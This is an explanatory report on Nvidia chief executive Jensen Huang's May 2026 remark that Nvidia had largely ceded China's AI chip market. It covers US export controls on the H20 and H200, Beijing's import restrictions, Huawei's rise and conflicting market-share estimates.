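# Jensen Huang's remark that Nvidia had largely ceded China to Huawei, and his place in Trump's Beijing visit

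## The companies, the chips and the dates

On 14 May 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, attended China's welcoming ceremony for President Donald Trump at the Great Hall of the People in Beijing. On 20 May Huang told the business channel CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's market for artificial intelligence (AI) chips to Huawei, a Chinese rival. News media in Asia and elsewhere have since contrasted the two events.

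CNBC's report of the interview, which Ubiratã Online (2026) reposted, ran under a photograph of Huang waving after the ceremony. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 29 June, contrasts the onlookers who mobbed Huang in Beijing with the company's poor sales in China. In September, *젠슨 황, 시진핑 방미 만찬 참석⋯中 돌파구 찾나* (정, 2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, recalled both the trip and the interview. Trump's Beijing visit took place in May. He returned to China in November 2026, six months after Huang's interview, and met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the 19th, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

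### AI chips and the two companies

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres. A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the products, repeating this for every word or part of a word in the answer. Training uses the same arithmetic on enormous quantities of text and corrects the weights slightly after each batch. An ordinary central processor (CPU) has perhaps a few dozen cores, each good at varied, step-by-step work. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first sold for video games, has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation at once, which suits AI far better.

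The usefulness of such a chip depends on more than the speed of its arithmetic. The model's weights are stored in memory beside the processor, and the chip can work no faster than they arrive, so memory bandwidth (the amount of data that memory delivers per second) often limits its speed. The largest models also need many chips at once, so the speed of the links between chips matters too. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia describes a liquid-cooled system that connects 72 Blackwell GPUs with 36 CPUs. US regulators have at different times based their limits on each of these properties, and Nvidia has redesigned its chips for China accordingly.

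Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, designs its chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. For the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion (92%) from data centres. CNBC reported that China had previously accounted for at least a fifth of data-centre revenue.

Huawei, a Shenzhen company best known abroad for phones and network equipment, also designs the Ascend line of AI chips. According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, the United States cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery in 2019 and later extended such restrictions to China in general. Huawei therefore has to rely on Chinese manufacturing. Industry analysts in the same story consider its Ascend 950 series roughly comparable, by some measures, to Nvidia's H200. The H200 is an older-generation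 chip, but it is still more powerful than any chip Nvidia designed for China under the 2023 limits. Huawei also links thousands of its chips into clusters.

### CUDA

A customer who leaves Nvidia has to replace software as well as hardware. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, includes extensions to common programming languages, a compiler that translates the code for the chip, and libraries of routines for the operations that AI models use most. Many researchers never write CUDA code themselves. They work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's routines for them.

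CUDA does not run on Huawei's chips, so Huawei supplies a separate platform for them. A company that switches to it from CUDA must find or write substitutes for the routines it depends on, tune them until they run fast enough, and check that its models still train properly. Its engineers must also learn new tools. This takes months of skilled work, so switching makes sense only if the rival chip is cheaper or easier to obtain.

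Nvidia built up this attachment by supplying tools and training free, and its users in turn tested software and sent back comments before commercial release, as Hilton explains in *Jensen Huang*. She cites a reported figure of 1.5 million Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform. The same kind of attachment could work against Nvidia, because a Chinese customer that has moved its code to Huawei's platform would have to move it again to return. Discussing the interview, eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) argues that each customer that shifts to Huawei makes Nvidia's recovery in China less certain, even if Washington relaxes its rules.

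### Export controls

Export controls are government rules that forbid or restrict the sale of listed technology to particular countries or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. A company that wants to export a listed chip to China must apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS can grant, refuse or tie to conditions. If BIS grants no licences, the requirement has the same effect as a ban, though it is not formally one. The rules also apply outside the United States, including to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan to Nvidia's designs.

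The export controls have had two large gaps. Smugglers have moved chips into China through other countries, and Hilton cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that smuggled American chips may provide as much as a third of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies have also rented computing time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. An analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) estimates that overseas centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. BIS issued a rule against such remote access on 16 November 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) says the rule took effect at once, while *Jensen Huang is back* gives the effective date as 19 November.

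Because of these gaps, Nvidia's sales inside China understate how much Chinese AI work runs on its chips. In December 2026, soon after Nvidia reinstated Huang following a brief resignation, Congress questioned him about the diversion of chips. He appeared first in private (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*) and then before the Senate Banking Committee (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

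### From 95% to almost nothing

Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had held "about 95% market share" in China before the controls, a figure that comes from the company itself.

The first broad restriction, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and certain equipment for making chips. The equipment restrictions took effect on 7 October 2022 and the chip restrictions on 21 October. The rule limited both what Nvidia could sell in China and what Huawei's Chinese suppliers could buy to manufacture a substitute.

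For chips, the main test in 2022 had two conditions, and a chip fell under the rule only if it met both:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more; and
- it scored 4,800 or more for processing power, a figure obtained by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

Nvidia could comply by slowing only the links between chips. It made the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with links of 400 gigabytes per second and no reduction in computing speed for AI work. NBC Miami reports that the company also moved some operations, including testing and distribution, out of China after the 2022 controls.

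BIS closed this route a year later with a rule published on 25 October 2023, according to Visual Compliance (2023), an export-compliance service. The rule dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself. Lower thresholds, one of which began at 2,400, applied to chips that packed a lot of processing power into a small area.

The H20 was Nvidia's answer. It performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 148 × 16 gives a score of 2,368, just under the line. Nvidia's H100, from the same Hopper generation of chips, scores nearly 16,000. But the H20 kept a memory bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second, slightly more than the standard H100 has, and for running models this matters a great deal. Take a model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each, or 60 gigabytes in all. To produce one word for one user, the chip has to read the whole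 60 gigabytes, which takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic, some 60 billion operations, takes less than half a millisecond. In that situation a chip with several times the processing power would spend most of the extra capacity waiting for data. (Training, and serving many users together, make heavier demands on arithmetic, and there the H20 falls well behind.)

In April 2025 the US government targeted these remaining strengths. On 9 April it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government had cited a risk that such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that officials had said on 14 April that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from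 new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) described the product line as "essentially useless" after the change. Nvidia had little room for another redesign. The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales but China sanctions take a multibillion dollar toll* quotes Huang as saying, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply."

The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a licence, but some accounts of Huang's interview leave out the year. CNBC's report of May 2026, as it appears on Ubiratã Online, gives the date only as "in April", which a reader would naturally take to mean April 2026. Nvidia (2025) gave the date as 9 April in results published on 28 May 2025, which also included a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer had a use for. The charge adds to the confusion because Nvidia assigns it to the first quarter of "fiscal 2026",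 which ended on 27 April 2025.

The mistaken date of April 2026 would make it seem that Washington had shut Nvidia out a few weeks before Huang flew to Beijing with the president. By then, US policy had been easing for months. The government granted licences for the H20 in August 2025, as Nvidia records in its annual report; Trump approved sales of the H200 in December; and BIS eased its licensing policy for that chip in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

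Nvidia's share did not drop to zero in April 2025. The brokerage Bernstein estimated it at about 40% for 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, while Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put it at 55%. The 15-point gap suggests that nobody outside the companies can measure this market closely. Both figures must be so high partly because Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, most of it before the new requirement. Bernstein forecast shares of around 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026.

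When Huang spoke to CNBC, even 8% looked too high. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors the government had approved licences for the H200 but the company had "yet to generate any revenue" from them. Nvidia left Chinese sales of data-centre chips out of its revenue forecast for the following quarter.

### Dates, April 2025 to December 2026

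| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | US government tells Nvidia that H20 exports to China need a licence | Nvidia |
| August 2025 | US government grants H20 licences | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales to selected Chinese customers | Reuters |
| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 applications | Reuters |
| February 2026 | US government permits limited H200 exports to particular Chinese customers | 정 |
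| 14 May 2026 | Huang attends the welcome ceremony for Trump in Beijing | Ubiratã Online |
| 20 May 2026 | Nvidia publishes quarterly results; Huang speaks to CNBC | Nvidia |
| July 2026 | First small H200 shipments go to China | 정 |
| 24 September 2026 | Scheduled date of Xi's talks with Trump in Washington | 정 |
| 12 November 2026 | Reuters reports Huang's resignation | Reuters |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS issues its rule on remote access to AI chips | Tang |
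| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China | Reuters |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Ng |
| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia reinstates Huang | Nvidia |
| 1 December 2026 | Huang answers questions at a closed congressional hearing | CBS News |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee | Hendrix |

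## Why a sale needs permission from Washington and Beijing

A Chinese company can install an H200 in a mainland data centre only if the United States allows the chip's export and China allows its import. In May 2026 Nvidia told investors that it could not offer a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments would approve. It could still ship gaming and workstation GPUs that fall outside the export controls.

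### Washington's terms

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee for the government. Nvidia had lobbied for this decision. The same terms covered the MI325X, a comparable chip from the American company AMD, according to the legal news service JD Supra (2026).

After the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still reviewing such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. BIS can still refuse any application. In the bureau's press release (BIS, 2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that sales under controlled conditions would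 "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### From order to licence

Suppose ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, wants 10,000 H200s. It can order them through an Nvidia partner such as Lenovo, which sells computers with the chips inside. The exporter then applies to BIS for the US licence, though ByteDance has to supply much of the information.

To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 for processing power, and its memory must deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new processing limit is almost nine times the H20's score. The H200 is well below both limits. It scores nearly 16,000 because it has the same processor as the H100, and its memory delivers about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's main Blackwell chips for data centres exceed both limits. The policy covers only models that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule,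 so Nvidia cannot use it for a new chip designed for China.

The exporter must also certify that filling the Chinese order will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for US users. This could be a serious obstacle, because Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it faced supply constraints as it prepared to ship both Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. H200s already in a warehouse should be much easier to certify than ones TSMC has yet to make.

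Exports of a chip to China and Macau are also capped at half of what US customers have received for use in the United States, measured in total processing power since the chip first went on sale. If US customers had received 600,000 H200s, Chinese buyers could receive 300,000 in total. American demand has largely moved to Blackwell, so the US total for the older H200 and the Chinese allowance probably both grow slowly.

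The remaining conditions concern the buyer and anyone who might use the chips through it. The exporter has to give BIS:

- confirmation that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them;
- a description of how the buyer screens its own customers and how it physically protects the chips;
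- a list of intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or that have a parent company there; and
- if the buyer rents out computing power, an assurance that neither it nor its customers will pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

BIS can check these statements by any method it considers appropriate, but the exporter has to get most of the information from the buyer. Nvidia acknowledges that it has no physical control over its products after a sale and must rely partly on the compliance programmes of customers and partners. It would therefore find it hard to detect a Chinese buyer that concealed a military user.

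### The detour through the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. If Nvidia shipped the same chip to China directly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, the license application would still face a presumption of denial.

Each shipment must also pass through an independent testing laboratory in the United States that is headquartered there and has no financial stake in the sale. The laboratory checks that the chips' processing power, memory and links do not exceed the figures in the application, and it can do this by testing a sample of its choosing. This should stop an exporter from sending a stronger chip under the H200's name, but it cannot show where the chips will end up.

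The 25% charge is an import tariff, triggered when the chips enter the United States. Trump ordered it on 14 January 2026 under Section 232, a provision of US trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds, and it took effect the same day as the BIS rule. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that it applies to a narrow set of chips, and products containing them, that are not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but they cannot do so here, according to the accounting firm EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). An exporter therefore has good reason to wait for Beijing's answer before bringing the chips to the United States.

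The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff collected when the chips enter the United States has a firmer legal basis than a fee on their sale to China. The government had tried a looser arrangement for the H20 in August 2025, when officials told Nvidia that they expected 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales. Nvidia says the government never published a regulation to that effect.

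Nvidia reported in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff's cost on to its customers and did not expect to do so on future sales.

### Beijing's approval

The United States set out its conditions in several pages of the Federal Register. China's conditions are harder to determine because accounts of them mostly describe instructions to companies. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) that Beijing had still not formally approved H200 imports as of 21 May. In its May filing, Nvidia wrote that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products.

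By August China had something closer to a procedure. Purchases needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, according to *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's summary of a *Financial Times* story. Officials can tighten or relax an unpublished instruction without announcing a change of policy, which suits a government that wants flexibility but makes planning very difficult for Nvidia.

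According to the same *Financial Times* story, cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), Beijing had let small batches of the chips into the mainland but wanted companies to keep the chips outside it. Regulators had told the companies they could ship them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

This preference conflicts with the American rule. If ByteDance wanted to put its H200s in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, the exporter would again face the presumption of denial, because BIS applies it to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Hong Kong avoids the conflict because US export controls treat it as part of China, so the easier policy can apply there. For Beijing, the chips would still be outside the mainland. But Hong Kong has too few data centres and too uncertain a power supply to take H200s in large numbers. The newspaper also reported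 that people familiar with the matter hoped Beijing would gradually loosen its limits.

Self-reliance is Beijing's best-documented motive. Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve, and an H200 in a mainland data centre may take the place of a Huawei chip. But China's AI companies also need computing power now, and 信報 says the reason for admitting the small batches is to help these companies catch up with American rivals. The two aims conflict, and rationing imported chips is an obvious compromise.

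Beijing has also raised security concerns. After members of the US Congress proposed mandatory features for American chips, China's government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did. But security concerns do not explain the August 2026 arrangement very well, because a hidden flaw would be as dangerous in ByteDance's first 10,000 chips as in the next 90,000.

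The evidence for bargaining is more circumstantial. An import permit that officials can grant one batch at a time gives Beijing something to offer or withhold in talks with Washington, as does its antitrust case against Nvidia. On 15 September 2025 China's competition regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. According to the finding, Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products, which it did to comply with US export controls.

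Published Chinese technical standards could eventually make approval even harder. Nvidia told investors that a Chinese agency had endorsed new standards for accelerators in new and renovated data centres, covering computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. A high minimum on the second measure would count heavily against the H20, which has low processing power and high memory bandwidth. The H200 would do better, but Nvidia warned that Beijing could apply the standards in a way that made it impossible to design a chip that met them.

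### Where the orders stuck

Nvidia says Washington granted H200 licences "beginning in" February 2026, while MLex wrote on 21 May that BIS had "recently" cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies. The two accounts are compatible, and most likely the first licences came in February and others followed, or became public, by May. The cleared buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com.

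The date of the licences matters for judging who was holding up the sales. Nvidia had held some of them for about three months when it reported its results on 20 May, but it had shipped no H20s, H200s or other Hopper chips for data centres to China in the quarter that ended on 26 April. If the licences had dated only from May, the lack of sales would mean little, since testing and shipping take time. Kress, the finance chief, reported no revenue from the licences on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), and told analysts, "we are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country."

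The first chips shipped in the summer. According to 信報, a senior US official told Congress in July that a small number of H200s had gone to China and Hong Kong. On 18 August the *Financial Times*, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in recent weeks and that a few other companies could soon get similar shipments. Washington had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 each. A week before the report, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told Chinese customers that they could again order products containing the H200.

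Nvidia confirmed the general picture in its filing of 26 August, which is firmer evidence than anonymous sources. It wrote that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that the company had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments". Those shipments accounted for less than 1% of its data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July.

The size of the backlog is less certain. Sources told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock and had reserved most of them for Chinese customers. Under the American volume cap, it could send that many to China only if US customers had received at least a million. Nvidia described the licensed quantities as "small amounts". In the first half of its fiscal year, it took a charge of $0.4 billion for H200 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to need. That is small compared with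 the value of half a million chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Perhaps the company expected to sell most of them elsewhere, or to China later. If it expected to sell them to China, it had little time, because it stopped the shipments in November.

### What 20,000 chips are worth

The deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came to about 20,000 chips. Nvidia does not publish a price for the H200, so the figures below use three assumed prices. They also assume that US customs values each chip at its selling price. The last column compares the order with Nvidia's total revenue of $81.62 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026.

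| Assumed price per chip | Value of 20,000 chips | 25% tariff | Order as share of quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $500 million | $125 million | 0.61% |
| $30,000 | $600 million | $150 million | 0.74% |
| $40,000 | $800 million | $200 million | 0.98% |

If the chips sold for $30,000 each, Nvidia would collect $600 million and pay $150 million of it to the US government. Under the 15% arrangement for the H20, the government's share would have been $90 million. If the H200 costs Nvidia about a quarter of its selling price, in line with the company's overall gross margin of 75%, making the chips would cost another $150 million. The tariff would then cut Nvidia's gross profit by a third, from $450 million to $300 million, but the sale would still be well worth making.

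Even at $40,000 a chip, an order of this size would amount to less than 1% of one quarter's revenue. Washington would let ByteDance and Tencent buy up to 200,000 chips in total, which would be worth $6 billion at $30,000 each, or about 7% of that quarter's revenue. If the two companies wanted all of those chips, Beijing's limits blocked up to $5.4 billion of sales.

Nvidia's August forecast of about $108.0 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumed none from data-centre computing products in China (S&P Global, 2026). Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia beat the forecast by $7.8 billion, more than the two companies' entire allowance of chips would have brought in at $30,000 each.

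## What Huang said, and how far it was true

Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had lost most of China's AI chip market because of US export controls, that Huawei would have a very good year, and that investors should not count on Chinese sales. Sales figures and later events support most of this. But his explanation left out Beijing, which by May 2026 was holding up sales that Washington had licensed. Huawei also could not meet the demand Nvidia left behind, and by November Chinese companies were short of chips.

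### The interview

CNBC's Sara Eisen interviewed Huang about several subjects, including China, on 20 May 2026, after Nvidia published its quarterly results. According to Ground News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), CNBC released its first piece from the interview the same day, with a headline about the AI company Anthropic.

In CNBC's report, Huang first described Chinese demand as large. He called Huawei a formidable competitor that had set records the year before and was very likely to "have an extraordinary year coming up", words Wccftech also quotes. He said China's chip companies in general were "doing quite well, because we've evacuated that market". He then made the remark about ceding the market, which Hilton quotes as "We've really largely conceded that market to them." He told investors to "expect nothing" from China, though he said Nvidia would be "delighted" to serve the market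 again.

"Them" may mean Chinese chipmakers in general, though most headlines take it to mean Huawei. CNBC places the sentence after one about China's whole "local ecosystem of chip companies", and Wccftech wrote that Huang had conceded the market "to local firms". The broader reading also fits the sales figures better. Huawei shipped only about half of the Chinese-made AI cards sold in China in 2025, and Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, a specialist chip designer, also gained from Nvidia's retreat.

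Headlines can also easily drop the word "largely", which matters because Nvidia had not left China entirely. It had given up on its main business there, AI chips for data centres, but it could still sell gaming and workstation GPUs and held US licences for small quantities of the H200.

### "Conceded", "ceded" and "evacuated"

English accounts of the interview use three verbs, "concede", "cede" and "evacuate", which imply different things about who made the decision. A politician who concedes an election accepts a result they did not want. "Ceded", Wccftech's paraphrase, is a word from treaties in which one state transfers territory to another, and it suggests that the owner agreed to the transfer and knew who would benefit. People evacuate a building because of a fire or an order, and they usually hope to go back.

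"Evacuated" comes closest to describing the events of April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20. In its quarterly report for the period that ended on 26 April 2026, Nvidia used a stronger term, saying it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, meaning that someone else had shut it out. "Conceded" implies a little more choice on Nvidia's part, and suits the one decision that was plainly its own, to stop including China in its forecasts.

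*Nvidia CEO says it has basically handed China's AI chip market*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, strayed furthest from Huang's original remark. It paraphrased him as saying that Nvidia had "basically handed" the market to Huawei "on a silver platter". The phrase may have come through a Chinese report, since it is a common English translation of 拱手讓人, an idiom for giving something up to another person with hands clasped in salute. In both languages it suggests that Nvidia gave away something it could have kept, although the newspaper mentioned the US restrictions in the same sentence.

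Translators into Korean and Vietnamese face a similar choice. In Korean, 양보하다 means to yield, often out of courtesy, while 내주다 can mean to lose a lead or position to a rival. In Vietnamese, *nhường* is used for giving up a seat to another passenger, and *để mất* means to let something be lost. The courteous verbs make a forced retreat sound like a favour to Huawei. The other two convey defeat, but a translator would still have to add a clause to explain that the US government had caused it.

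### A record quarter without China

Nvidia had already reported the best quarterly results in its history when Huang spoke. Revenue was $81.6 billion, up 85% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter, according to Nvidia. Net income was $58.3 billion, though pre-tax income included $15.9 billion of gains on investments in other firms. The board approved another $80 billion of share buybacks and raised the quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents.

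In the same quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of Hopper chips for data centres to China, about 10% of its revenue. A year later it sold none there, but its total revenue had grown by $37.6 billion, about eight times the lost sales. With results this strong, Huang could be blunt about China because he had less reason to keep investors hoping.

Nvidia forecast revenue of $91.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. Kress described the exclusion as "consistent with last quarter" on the earnings call that afternoon, according to Nvidia's transcript. An investor who cut an estimate of Nvidia's next quarter after hearing "largely conceded" would therefore have subtracted the lost Chinese sales twice.

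"Expect nothing" was advice about what to put in a forecast. It did not mean that Nvidia would refuse an order, and any Chinese sales would have been added to the published figure. The advice was sound, since the small deliveries that began in the summer barely affected Nvidia's revenue.

Huang had sounded more hopeful a few days before the CNBC interview, when he told Bloomberg Television at a Dell event that "over time the Chinese market will open up". Digibangla Tech's *Nvidia Eyes China Chip Comeback Amid Trade Tensions* reports the quotation second-hand, so the wording may differ from the broadcast. The two statements are compatible, since the CNBC remark concerns the next few quarters and the Bloomberg one gives no date. But a reader who saw only one of the interviews would have thought Huang was predicting a comeback (Bloomberg) or had given up (CNBC).

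### The similar statement of October 2025

Huang had described the loss of China even more starkly seven months earlier. As Ma (2025) reported in Fortune on 19 October, Huang told the financial firm Citadel that Nvidia was "100% out of China" and said, "We went from 95% market share to 0%." Nvidia had already left China out of all its forecasts, and he called any sales there "a bonus".

Anyone who dates the remark to October has probably confused it with this statement, in which Huang discussed the same subject and gave investors the same advice. He used the words "largely conceded" in the May 2026 interview.

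Nvidia had warned of the outcome still earlier. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May 2025, the company told analysts that losing access to a Chinese market worth nearly $50 billion would benefit its foreign competitors. Almost exactly a year later, Huang was describing that risk as fact.

Huang's figure of 0% was wrong if it meant Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2025. According to the market-research firm IDC, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI cards in China that year, more than any other company. His 0% makes sense only as a description of Nvidia's new sales of AI chips for data centres at the time he spoke.

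### What the market shares measure

Estimates of Nvidia's position in China differ so widely that a choice of source could make the remark look either obvious or false.

| Period | Type of figure | Nvidia | Huawei | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | Company claim | about 95% | not given | Huang |
| 2025 | Count of AI cards shipped | 55% | 20% | IDC |
| 2025 | Brokerage estimate | about 40% | about 40% | Bernstein |
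| First half of 2026 | Figure from an unnamed data firm | 34% | 28% | 快科技 |
| 2026 | Brokerage forecast | about 8% | about 50% | Bernstein |

The IDC figures have the clearest method. Reuters reviewed the firm's report, and Khaleej Times published the story as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, AMD 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million. Among the Chinese companies, Huawei shipped around 812,000 cards, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000 each.

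A count of cards treats a weak card and a powerful one as equals. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei says that its Atlas 350 accelerator, launched in March 2026, has nearly three times the performance of the H20. Suppose that a data centre bought three H20s and one Atlas 350. Huawei would have 25% of the cards but roughly half of the computing power. A third analyst, who counted money, might get yet another answer, and differences of this kind may explain much of the gap between IDC's 55% and Bernstein's 40%. (Hutong Research's 55% for 2025 is so close a match that it may well come from IDC.)

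IDC must also have counted many cards besides H20s. Nvidia's $4.6 billion of sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025 equals about 380,000 H20s at an assumed $12,000 each, and the licence requirement then cut off the supply. Most of the 2.2 million cards were therefore probably cheaper models, or chips that server makers had bought earlier and were still building into machines.

The figures for the first half of 2026 come from *出口管制埋下伏笔*, an article that the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) published on the portal iFeng. The article does not name the firm that supplied its data. Its 2025 figures, 55% for Nvidia and 20.3% for Huawei, match IDC's, so the newer ones may also come from IDC.

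The 34% figure for Nvidia seems to contradict Huang's remark. The company shipped no Hopper chips for data centres to China between late January and late April 2026, and the first H200s arrived in July. Old stock and workstation cards not subject to export controls could explain part of the difference. So could smuggled chips, if the data firm counts servers as Chinese companies install them rather than relying on Nvidia's own sales.

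The same article cites a forecast that foreign companies would have less than 10% of the market in 2026 as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with 34% for the first half. Even if Nvidia sold nothing after June, its share for the year would drop below 10% only if the market were more than 2.4 times as large in the second half as in the first. The two figures almost certainly measure different things.

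Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence for Huang's claim, because he was talking about his company's sales, which had fallen from $4.6 billion in a quarter to nothing. The outside estimates are more useful for the direction of change, and they agree that Nvidia's share was falling fast and Huawei's was rising.

### Nvidia chips outside the Chinese sales figures

Chinese companies kept using Nvidia's chips after Nvidia stopped selling them. Market share measures only one year's purchases, and most of the cards Chinese companies bought through 2025 were presumably still running in 2026.

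Chinese companies also rented computing power abroad, roughly 30% of their total by Hutong's estimate. Kok and colleagues cite a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that this overseas capacity would equal about one million H100s at the end of 2026 and, without new US restrictions, 2.8 million a year later. Combining the 30% share with the 2026 figure gives Chinese companies the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s, with about 2.3 million of that at home.

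Nvidia's Chinese sales need not include any of the rented capacity, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. If a Taiwanese company buys the chips, builds them into servers and sells the servers to a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia records a Taiwanese sale, even if ByteDance is the only user. In November 2026, for example, bankers were arranging a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. They paused work on it after the US government restricted remote access.

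Smuggling also brings an unknown number of Nvidia chips into China. In December 2026 Huang told US legislators that buyers had diverted Nvidia chips there (Dent, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*).

### Who closed the market

Huang blamed US export controls for Nvidia's position in China. He had good reason to blame them for the original loss of business. In 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. In 2023 it barred the first substitutes Nvidia made for Chinese customers, and in April 2025 it in effect barred the H20. Chinese customers had bought each of these products for as long as they could. IDC's figures also show Nvidia still in first place in 2025, which would be strange if customers had simply preferred Huawei.

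The explanation fits May 2026 less well, when Nvidia had US licences for the H200 but still lacked Beijing's approval. According to an Associated Press story, carried by ChinaTechNews as *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), US controls stalled Nvidia's sales, and by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging the use of Chinese chips.

In its quarterly report, Nvidia blamed US controls for shutting it out of China and treated Beijing's pressure on customers mainly as an obstacle to any return.

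Defenders of Huang's version can reply that Beijing was reacting to Washington. A government has good reason to develop its own chips after watching a foreign supplier lose permission to sell one product after another. Reuters' account of the IDC report supports them by describing Beijing as growing more cautious about foreign chips after successive rounds of US controls. In 2025 the Chinese state also began a new wave of spending on AI data centres, and many of the projects carried an implicit instruction to "buy Chinese".

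However, China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, already set targets for replacing foreign semiconductors. Officials would probably have put some pressure on customers to buy from Huawei anyway once it had a usable product. The controls made that pressure much easier to apply by giving customers a commercial reason to comply. 快科技 describes buyers who used to choose the most powerful chip and now look first for a supplier that can keep delivering.

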